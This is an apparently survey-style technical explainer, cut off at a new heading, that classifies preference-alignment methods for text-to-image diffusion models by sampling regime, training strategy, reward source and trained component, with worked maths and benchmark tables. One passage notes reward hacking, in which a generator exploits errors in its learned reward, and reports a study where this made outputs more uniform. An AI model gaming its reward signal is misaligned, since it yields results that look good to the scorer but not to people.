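# Classifying preference alignment methods for text-to-image diffusion models: sampling regime, training strategy, reward source and trained component

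## How an image generator is tuned to preferences, and the questions that sort the methods

Text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Preference alignment is a further round of training that adjusts a finished generator so that people, or some stand-in for people, like its pictures better. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as now a central part of building these systems, and notes that Stability AI applied one such method to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3. Dozens of methods exist, but a few questions are enough to sort them, each about a particular point in how a generator is trained or produces images.

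### Training and sampling a diffusion model

Training starts from finished images and destroys them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later text-to-image models adapt. Take an image $x_0$ from the training set, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

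$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. It is the product of the factors $1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$, where $\beta_s$ is the variance of the noise at step $s$. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ steps and increased the variance linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the image's weight in the mixture is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1000, where almost only noise remains. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. The loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$.

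To make a new picture, start from pure noise $x_T$ and apply the denoising step for $t = T, T-1, \dots, 1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$$

Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a small amount of fresh noise $z$ (none at the last step). The fresh noise makes a step random, so one $x_t$ can lead to many different $x_{t-1}$. Much of preference alignment depends on this randomness. The full sequence from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is called the trajectory.

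The network in a text-to-image model also takes the prompt $c$ as input. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser et al., 2024) presents Stable Diffusion 3. As is typical, this model works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate pretrained network produces and later expands, and uses pretrained text encoders to turn the prompt into lists of numbers. The text encoders stay frozen while the image model is trained.

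Stable Diffusion 3 is also a flow-matching model. Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the noisy image lies on a straight line between the picture and the noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network learns the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction along that line, again by squared error. To generate an image, the sampler starts at $t=1$ and moves against the predicted velocity in small steps until $t=0$, usually without adding noise on the way. The learned paths curve because many training images pass through similar noisy points and the network learns an average. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium therefore takes 40 steps by default, whereas a perfectly straight path would need only one. The straight line did not improve results by itself. Esser and colleagues ranked 61 ways of setting up the training, each tested on two datasets. The plain straight-line version had an average rank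 of 5.67, behind an older noise-predicting setup at 2.88. It took the lead, at 1.54, once they trained it more often on the middle values of $t$, where the prediction is hardest.

One more device belongs to nearly every text-to-image model. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, training replaces the prompt with an empty one at random, so a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. Sampling then combines the two predictions:

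$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

With $w=0$, the prediction made with the prompt is unchanged. With a positive $w$, the formula exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the prediction for a pixel is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, $w=2$ gives 0.9. This improves individual images but makes them more alike. Papers define $w$ differently. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) writes the mixture as $w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, so its $w$ is larger by one and $w=1$ means no guidance.

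### Why this training misses what people prefer

The loss measures how well the network predicts noise on a collection of existing images. It doesn't include anyone's judgment of the outputs, and it tracks visual quality only loosely. Ho and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with two different losses. The stricter loss, a proper bound on the likelihood of the data, gave a better statistical fit than the simplified loss above (3.70 bits per dimension, against 3.75) but much worse pictures. They compared the pictures using FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The stricter loss scored 13.51 and the simplified loss 3.17. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that likelihood is not a faithful proxy for visual quality. FID is also limited, because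 it measures only resemblance to a dataset and doesn't directly measure whether anyone would choose the picture.

The training data also limit what a prompt can achieve. Captions hardly ever mention file size, for example, so no prompt can reliably produce an image that compresses well (Black and colleagues). More ordinary requests fail too. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. The 2023 model SDXL drew a single requested object 98% of the time, but got the count right only 39% of the time and the relative position 15% of the time. Further training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's own checks as the reward raised its accuracy from 63% to 95%. Training with a reward for rendering requested text raised accuracy on that task from 59% to 92%. Both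 rewards were rules, so these results are little evidence about taste, but they show how much a pretrained generator can still learn when the training signal is based on the finished picture.

Ordinary training does move a model roughly toward what people prefer. Esser and colleagues found that as their models grew, a lower loss on held-out images correlated closely with higher ratings from people. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a performance ceiling that comes from a static dataset and a reconstruction loss, which seems fair if "ceiling" refers to a given model and dataset. Guidance can't remove this ceiling. Raising $w$ strengthens the effect of the prompt, but the formula contains no information about which of two faithful images people would prefer.

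### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To bring in such information, Black and colleagues and, independently, Fan and colleagues described denoising in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The translation is short:

- The state is what the model has in front of it at a given moment: the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c, t, x_t)$.
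- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, which then becomes part of the next state.
- The policy is the rule for choosing actions, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$. In other words, the policy is the generator.
- The reward is $r(x_0, c)$, a number for the finished image given its prompt. It arrives after the last step; every earlier step earns zero.

The gain is a practical one. Nobody can compute the probability that a diffusion model produces one particular finished image, because that would mean adding up every trajectory that could lead to it. A single step is easy. It is a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_\theta$ that the network supplies and a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, so

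$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const.}$$

Training can therefore raise the probability of the steps that led to a good picture and lower that of the steps that led to a bad one. This works for any reward, including one based on file size. The older alternative treats the entire image as a single action and multiplies the ordinary training loss by the reward. Black and colleagues point out that this optimises the expected reward only very approximately, because the ordinary loss is only a bound on the log-probability.

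This approach has two problems. The first is that a 40-step trajectory receives only one reward, which doesn't show which step produced a defect such as a sixth finger. The second is that flow-matching models normally sample without adding fresh noise, so $\sigma_t = 0$, the policy has only one action in each state, and the formula above divides by zero. Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) avoids the second problem by switching to a random sampler that keeps the same distribution of noisy images at every $t$.

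### The shared objective: reward minus a penalty

Maximising the reward alone is risky. A reward is a stand-in for what people want, and Fan and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to it and lose skills that it had before. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and to charge for moving away from it:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x_0\sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[r(x_0,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)$$

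(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the noise variances $\beta_t$; the literature commonly uses the same symbol for both.) The first term is the average reward of the images the model generates. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big)$ over those images, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) states the same objective for both diffusion and flow matching models.

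A model free to take any shape would reach the optimum at

$$p^*(x_0\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_0,c)/\beta\big)$$

so $\beta$ works as an exchange rate. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to draw two images and their rewards differ by 1. At $\beta=1$ the tuned model draws the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, and the worse image has in effect vanished. An image that the reference model would never draw stays impossible however high its reward.

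This form of the penalty has the same problem as before, because it requires the probabilities of finished images. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is never smaller than the divergence at the end, and they penalise that sum instead. When both models use the same variance, each term is $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, the squared distance between the two models' proposed means, scaled by the variance. The original method of Black and colleagues maximises the reward without a penalty.

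### From comparisons to rewards

People are poor at giving a picture 6.8 out of 10 and then giving the same picture 6.8 a week later. Picking the better of two is easier, so much of the human feedback in this field consists of preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry model links such choices to a reward. It assumes that every image has a score and that the chance of preferring image A to image B depends only on the gap:

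$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If image A scores 2 and image B scores 1 for the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere", the gap is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 comparisons in 100 should favour A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, so this kind of reward has no natural zero, and a score of 2 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

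A reward model learns from many pairs of images to give scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, it scores both images, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the annotator picked B, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the training step moves the two scores towards each other.

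This assumption limits which preferences the model can represent. If a third image C has a score of 0, the model predicts that A beats C in 88% of comparisons, regardless of how people judge that pair. If a crowd prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three preferences, and the model can only fit a compromise. The formula nevertheless underlies both main routes to alignment. One route fits a separate reward model and then maximises its output. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces $r$ with a quantity computed from the generator's own probabilities and trains on the pairs directly.

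### Five questions to ask of any method

Wu, Si and colleagues released the survey *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* in February 2025, and a journal version, *Preference alignment on diffusion models*, appeared online in *Computer Science Review* in February 2026. They sort the methods along four axes, which they call sampling, training strategy, reward feedback and modality. The sampling axis contains two distinctions, so the scheme comes to five questions.

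1. Does training make new images? A method is online if the generator produces images while training goes on and receives rewards for them. It is offline if training relies on material that somebody collected beforehand.
2. Which version of the model made the images? A method is on-policy if the version that made them is the version under training, and off-policy if the two differ. The survey draws this line only among online methods.
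3. How does the feedback change the weights? The survey's answers are reinforcement learning, DPO and "others". The last group includes self-play, in which a model competes with earlier versions of itself.
4. Who gives the feedback? Either people annotate images or another AI model does, and many datasets mix the two.
5. Which part learns? "Modality" is the survey's word for this. Textual methods improve the prompt or the way the system encodes it, visual methods update the diffusion model, and some do both.

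The definitions behind the first two questions appeared earlier, in almost the same words, in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), where they covered language and speech models as well as image generators.

Wu and colleagues then classify individual methods in a table, which by a recount lists 29 online methods and 7 offline ones. Of the 29 online methods, 24 appear under reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2 under DPO and 3 under "others". All 7 offline methods are marked as DPO. The first and third questions are separate, though easy to confuse, since the two online DPO entries, both for video, learn from pairs and still generate new material throughout training. The table has no column for on-policy and off-policy, and some of its entries are open to dispute, so answering the second question in particular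 requires checking the original papers.

### One training loop, four versions

The four terms online, offline, on-policy and off-policy are easiest to keep apart in a toy example with one prompt and 100 updates:

```
set θ to the weights of the pretrained model
repeat 100 times:
    take four images and their scores      (the only line that changes)
    adjust θ once, so that high-scoring images become more likely
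```

| Version | Source of the four images | Images made during training | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The current model draws four new ones for every update | 400 | Online, on-policy |
| B | The current model draws four, and the loop uses them for four updates in a row | 100 | Online; on-policy for the first update of each four, off-policy for the other three |
| C | The current model draws four for every update and puts them in a store of the latest 40; the loop picks four from the store at random | 400 | Online, off-policy |
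| D | A folder of 400 images that a different model drew before training began | 0 | Offline, off-policy |

Version A is the cleanest and the most wasteful, because each image serves for one update and then goes in the bin. Drawing is the slow part, so it is tempting to get more out of every batch, as version B does. But after the first update $\theta$ has moved, and the four images now come from a model that no longer exists. Black and colleagues are explicit about this: their basic formula for the gradient allows one update per round of image-making, because it holds only for images from the current weights. To go further they multiply each step's contribution by the importance ratio,

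$$\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

A step that the current model is 1.2 times as likely to take as the old one counts 1.2 times. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models are far apart, so they also limit how much the ratio can change an update. (Plenty of writers still call a loop like B on-policy, since the lag is only a few updates.)

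Version C most often causes confusion. It is online even though most of its images are old, because the model keeps generating new images and the scorer keeps scoring them. Reinforcement learning researchers settled on this usage before it was applied to image generators. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts algorithms with a store of past experience as online because they alternate between improving the policy and using it to collect more data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "off-policy" for every algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions, and notes that "fully off-policy" sometimes means that no new data are collected. It uses "offline" for that case to avoid confusion. Writers on image generation also use "online" in some other senses.

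In version D the folder stays fixed while $\theta$ changes, so offline training is almost always off-policy. The only exception is the first update if the dataset came from the pretrained model itself, because the model being trained is then still the one that generated the images. Fan and colleagues compared their online method with a supervised method that used such a dataset. The supervised method can only imitate good images that the pretrained model could already generate, while the online method can move towards images that the pretrained model would hardly ever have produced.

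## Who judges the images: people, reward models, vision-language models or rules

The feedback source is the first thing to choose, because it limits how the model can be trained. A fixed set of human comparisons is enough for DPO, but online training needs feedback on newly generated images, so a reward model must first be trained on the comparisons. A scorer that runs on demand can rate images during training, or it can rate a batch once so that the best and worst images form a pair. If the score is also differentiable with respect to the pixels, training can follow its gradient.

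### People choosing between pictures

The most direct source is a person who sees several images for one prompt and picks the best. Pick-a-Pic gathered such choices through a web application, with prompts from its users. For ImageRewardDB, an annotation company supplied people who rated and ranked images. The first Human Preference Dataset, HPD v1, drew on a Discord community of Stable Diffusion users, and HPD v2 on paid annotators. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of diffusion alignment, give the sizes:

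| Dataset | Prompts | Annotations | Who judged | Reward model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | 25,205 | 25,205 | 2,659 experienced users | HPS v1 |
| ImageRewardDB | 8,878 | 136,892 | An annotation company | ImageReward |
| Pick-a-Pic v1 | 37,523 | 584,747 | 6,394 web users | PickScore |
| HPD v2 | 107,915 | 798,090 | 57 employed annotators | HPS v2 |

Pick-a-Pic has since grown. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 851,293 usable pairs in version 2 after dropping the 12% that were ties, and most recent papers train on this set.

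Human judging mainly takes labour. HPD v2 averages 14,000 judgments per annotator, compared with about 91 per Pick-a-Pic user. Rankings make such numbers feasible because ordering four images settles six pairs. The work may also need to be repeated. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Without Preference Image Pairs* that comparisons of one generator's images may lose their value when a new generator replaces it.

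When people choose between two images, their choice combines everything they care about, including whether the image fits the prompt, whether it looks well made and whether they like it. The choice also shows only which image they prefer, not whether either is good. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows images from Pick-a-Pic v2 that won despite mangled details and unnatural colours because the alternative was worse. The labels also depend on who makes them. Discord enthusiasts aren't representative of the general public, and a dataset with 57 annotators reflects only those people's tastes, however many pairs it contains.

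Some datasets collect more than a choice between images. For RichHF-18K, 27 trained annotators marked the implausible regions of each image and the words of the prompt that it had missed. These marks show what went wrong, but there are only 17,760 annotations. The Picsart Image-Social dataset doesn't ask people to judge images. It uses records of how often people on an editing platform reworked each other's images, which provide 3 million signals from 1.5 million users. Liu and colleagues caution that these signals may reflect how easy an image is to reuse more than how good it is.

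### Reward models trained on those choices

Researchers usually build a reward model from CLIP, a network that places images and texts in one numerical space so that an image is close to its caption, or from BLIP, another network trained on images and text. They then train the model on the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. Scoring an image takes a single pass through the network, so judging hundreds of thousands of images takes little compute.

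The standard test is to show the model pairs it hasn't trained on and count how often it gives the higher score to the image that people preferred. Guessing gets 50%. Liu and colleagues collected these percentages from several papers:

| Scorer | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 54.3 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
| Aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt | 57.4 | 72.6 | 56.8 |
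| ImageReward | 65.1 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models do best on the dataset they came from. That fits PickScore and HPS v2 here, but ImageReward trails HPS v2 on its own data, by only 0.6 points. On HPD v2, ImageReward does worse than plain CLIP and worse than a score that ignores the prompt. The winning images in HPD v2 are apparently often just the better-looking ones, so success on that dataset is weak evidence that a scorer can tell whether an image follows its prompt. Part of the gap between these scores and 100% comes from disagreement between people, which no model could predict.

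HPS v3 (2025) accompanies a newer dataset, HPD v3, which includes professional photographs as well as generated images. Its scores are on a different scale from the others. Chen and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts and reported averages of 5.98 on HPS v3, 20.65 on PickScore and 0.16 on ImageReward. The ImageReward score was −0.01 when He and colleagues tested the same model, also on Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts. Readers can therefore safely compare gains only within one paper's table.

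A reward model reproduces the faults in its labels and adds its own errors, which training can exploit (reward hacking). Chen and colleagues found that a generator trained against a learned reward scored higher on preference but produced images that were more alike in style.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and answers in words. It can label a dataset once. GPT-4 Vision produced the 1.2 million annotations of VisionPrefer, which cover prompt-following, fidelity, aesthetics and harmlessness. VP-Score, the reward model trained on them, reached 66.3% on ImageRewardDB, 79.4% on HPD v2 and 67.1% on Pick-a-Pic v1, about the same as the models trained on human choices.

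It can also judge images during training. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, have OpenAI's o4-mini write a checklist for each prompt and then mark every image against it:

1. They query o4-mini several times, asking for ten criteria each time, such as the right number of objects or correctly spelled text. They shuffle the list of aspects in the instructions between queries so that the order doesn't bias the result.
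2. They pool the answers, and o4-mini selects the ten criteria that matter most for the prompt.
3. For each generated image, o4-mini answers 1 or 0 on every criterion: fully met or not.
4. The reward is the average, so an image that meets seven of the ten gets 0.7.

A developer can read why an image lost points and can change what training rewards by editing the instructions. The drawback is the number of queries. Each training epoch on a diffusion model used 48 prompts with 24 images each, which required 11,520 yes-or-no answers, or ten per image.

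Ten annotators checked 1,000 of the criteria and found 98.1% consistent with the prompt. o4-mini's judgments matched theirs in 94.8% of cases, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy if most images met most criteria, because always answering "yes" would then also match people well. Counting was its clearest weakness. It miscounted intertwined bicycles and overlapping zebras, more often when the images were badly drawn. Feng and colleagues also trained two generators that build images piece by piece instead of denoising them. The smaller one's counting accuracy on GenEval fell from 25.0% to 24.7%, while the larger one's rose from 45.6% to 61.3%.

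The same experiments compare several judges with the rest of the training held fixed. One of them is UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on human preferences to return a single score. The diffusion model Qwen-Image started with 84.1% accuracy on GenEval. Training with the checklist raised this to 90.9%, while training with UnifiedReward lowered it to 81.7% and HPS v2 to 79.4%. So a reward built from general preferences can make a model worse at following instructions. GenEval does favour the checklist, since both are largely about objects, colours and positions. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the model's score rose from 82.4 to 86.2 with the checklist and 86.0 with UnifiedReward.

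Liu and colleagues mention another fault of vision-language judges, positional bias, where the verdict depends on the order of the images. They also point out that the judge's ability limits the quality of its labels.

### Rules

A rule calculates the reward with a fixed formula. Liu and colleagues, in the Flow-GRPO experiments, trained one model to count and another to write. The counting reward is

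$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number that an object detector finds in the picture. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. Five giraffes also get 0.75. Nine would get −0.25, since nothing in the formula stops at zero. For prompts about colour or position, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest only if the colour or position is right too.

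The writing reward is

$$r = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right)$$

Here $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters in the requested text, and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text. If the prompt asks for a sign that says "OPEN TODAY", which is ten characters with the space, and the image reads "OPFN TODEY", two characters need changing, so the reward is $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$.

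Rules need no annotators, and the formulas themselves cost almost nothing to run. Their limit is that somebody has to know the right answer in advance. The Flow-GRPO prompts therefore came from templates, including 20,000 requests for signs whose wording GPT-4o supplied. A rule is also blind to whatever it doesn't check, and an ugly picture of four giraffes gets full marks. Nor is it free of machine error, because the count comes from a trained detector. (File size, one of the rewards that Black and colleagues used, is a purer case: no network takes part in measuring it.)

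Still, training with a narrow rule can improve a model on cases it wasn't trained on. After training on prompts for two to four objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

### Getting by with few new labels

Three recent methods try to avoid collecting comparisons. All three depend on human judgment somewhere, but in different places.

Chen and colleagues use real photographs as the winning images. They take professional photographs from HPD v3 and keep the more colourful ones. A second network finds the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an older image model repaints that region, usually badly. The original and the spoiled copy make a pair. Of these pairs they keep the 512 whose photographs have the highest PickScore. Training has two stages: the first moves the generator towards the photographs and away from its own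 images, and the second applies Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models, to the pairs. The comparison is with Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs:

| Model | PickScore | HPS v3 | DeQA (image quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| with Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| with photographs, 512 pairs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
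| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| with Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| with photographs, 512 pairs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred the photograph-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the baselines.

The ratio of 512 to 851,000 overstates the reduction in data, because PickScore, which selected the photographs, was trained on more than half a million human choices. PickScore is also one of the metrics used to evaluate the results. The photographs come from the same dataset as HPS v3, the metric on which the gains look largest. Most of the improvement doesn't come from the pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second stage alone raised HPS v3 from 5.98 to 6.11, the first stage alone raised it to 6.83, and the two together raised it to 7.33.

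The images may not have to be real, either. Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai and got 8.67 on HPS v3 and 21.57 on PickScore, well above the scores with photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because choosing examples carefully matters more than where they come from, or because the reward models' training data biases them toward generated images.

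Cheng Xian and colleagues keep the image and change the prompt. Their method, text preference optimisation (TPO), starts from a picture with an accurate caption and has a language model write a false one, turning "three trees" into "five trees" or "inside" into "outside". The generator then learns that the true caption suits the picture better. To measure how well a caption $c$ suits an image, add noise $\epsilon$ to the image and compare how well the trained model and the frozen reference model predict that noise:

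$$s(c, x_0) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

The score is positive when training has reduced the error. If the error with the true caption has fallen from 0.12 to 0.10 and the error with the false one has risen from 0.12 to 0.13, the scores are 0.02 and −0.01. Training widens the gap between these scores using the Bradley–Terry formula, which here compares two captions instead of the usual two images. Without a limit, this training eventually damaged image quality, because the model could keep widening the gap by getting worse on false captions. The method therefore restricts how much the false caption can contribute.

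On the HPD v2 test prompts, the TPO model's image scored higher on PickScore than Stable Diffusion 1.5's in 83% of cases, against 77% for Diffusion-DPO. But that version of Diffusion-DPO had no human-labelled pairs, and its losing images came from the false captions. Ordinary further training on the captioned images alone reached 76%, so most of the gain over the starting model came from good pictures. In a second test, Diffusion-DPO trained on human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic, while TPO trained on only the winning image from each pair and so still relied on human choices. Diffusion-DPO was slightly ahead on PickScore (71.6% against 70.6%), while TPO led on CLIP, HPS v2 and ImageReward. The false captions provide information about whether a picture fits the words, but not about which of two faithful pictures is more attractive.

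SAIL, by He and colleagues, uses the generator to rank its own images. It begins with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human preference pairs, 6% of Pick-a-Pic v2. The slightly improved model then generates eight images for each new prompt and ranks them with the score $s$ above, averaged over ten random draws of noise. An image ranks high if training on the human pairs has made the model better at denoising it. The best and worst images for each prompt form a new pair. SAIL mixes these new pairs with some of the original human pairs and repeats the training.

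| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.62 | −0.01 | 26.21 |
| After 50,000 human pairs | 20.80 | 0.07 | 26.38 |
| After three rounds of SAIL | 21.00 | 0.23 | 26.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO on all the human pairs | 21.07 | 0.21 | 26.57 |

SAIL ends slightly behind full-data Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, the scorer trained on Pick-a-Pic users, and ahead on the other two. It needs more computation, since three rounds with 50,000 prompts require generating 400,000 images. It also has to keep training on the original human pairs. Without them, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 in the second round, where the full method reached 20.95. Images from different random starts also began to look alike, and the model became a worse judge. Self-judging seems to get much more out of human labels, but there's no sign here that it can replace them.

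### Why "human or AI feedback" is too coarse

Wu and colleagues classify each method in their table as using human or AI feedback. A reward model fits both categories because it is a machine trained on human labels, and the table handles this inconsistently. DPOK, which trains against ImageReward, counts as human. RAHF counts as AI, although it is the model trained on labels from the 27 annotators of RichHF-18K. Black and colleagues' DDPO counts as human, even though one of its rewards is file size. SPIN-Diffusion, a self-play method, also counts as human, although the survey says it removes the need for human preference data.

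Two separate entries would fix most of this: who produced the labels, and what the training loop queries.

| Method | Who produced the labels | What training queries |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | Web users | Nothing |
| Flow-GRPO with PickScore | Web users | A reward model |
| Flow-GRPO for counting | Nobody; the prompt fixes the answer | An object detector and a formula |
| RubricRL | o4-mini | o4-mini |
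| Photographs as winners | Nobody directly; PickScore chose the photographs | Nothing |
| TPO | A language model, which wrote the false captions | Nothing |
| SAIL | Web users for 50,000 pairs, then the generator | The generator and a frozen copy |

The first entry shows whose taste and mistakes the generator is likely to learn. The second affects the choice of training method. A method that learns from pairs suits training that queries nothing. If training queries a scorer, the choice depends on whether the scorer is differentiable, meaning that you can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score.

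ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 are differentiable, so training can use their gradients to push the generator directly towards higher scores. Clicks, counts and edit distances change in jumps, so they provide no such gradients. A vision-language model could in principle supply them, for instance through the probability it gives to the answer "yes", but o4-mini returns only text through OpenAI's interface. Policy-gradient methods need only the score, so they work with every scorer in the table.

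## Training by policy gradient: from DDPO to Flow-GRPO

A score for a finished image doesn't show which pixels to change, so policy-gradient methods learn by trial and error. The generator makes many images with some randomness at every denoising step, and training then makes the random choices that led to high-scoring images more likely. DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) and DPOK brought this approach to text-to-image models in 2023, and Flow-GRPO extended it to flow-matching models in 2025.

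### From one reward to an update for every step

The aim is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)]$. Changing the weights $\theta$ doesn't change the reward of any given image, only how often the model produces it. So the calculation starts from the probability of a whole trajectory:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

The gradient of the average reward is the sum, over all trajectories, of the reward times $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, this is again an average over trajectories that the model itself generates, and sampling can estimate it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights:

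$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

This is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning formula from 1992, which Black and colleagues use as the simplest version of DDPO. The reward appears only as a multiplier and is never differentiated, so it can be either a file size or a neural network's score.

The Gaussian form of each step shows what the update does. For a single pixel,

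$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \frac{x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta}{\sigma_t^2}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta$$

and $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$ is just the fresh noise that the sampler added. Suppose the network proposed a mean of 0.50, the standard deviation was 0.05 and the noise moved the pixel to 0.53. The factor in front is $0.03/0.0025 = 12$. A reward of 1 moves the mean up, towards where the noise happened to push the pixel, and a reward of −1 moves it down. One trajectory carries very little information, because most of those pushes had nothing to do with the reward. Over thousands of trajectories the irrelevant pushes roughly cancel.

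Raw rewards make this cancellation slow. Aesthetic scores run from 1 to 10, so they are always positive, and the formula would make every step it saw more likely, only some more than others. Subtracting a typical reward for the prompt fixes this without changing the average gradient, because $\nabla\log p$ averages to zero. The result is called the advantage, $A$. One round of DDPO then goes as follows:

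1. Generate 256 images in 50 steps each, and keep every noisy image along with the log-probability of every step.
2. Score the finished images.
3. Subtract a running average of the rewards for the same prompt and divide by their running standard deviation.
4. Multiply the gradient of every step's log-probability by the advantage of the image it led to, add everything up and update the weights.

All 50 steps of a trajectory receive the same advantage, whichever of them did the good or the harm.

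Step 4 has to account for classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. Black and colleagues found that results deteriorated quickly after the first round if they trained only the prediction made with the prompt. They suspect that each update upset the balance between the two. They instead trained the combined prediction, with the guidance weight fixed at 5.

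### Several updates from one batch

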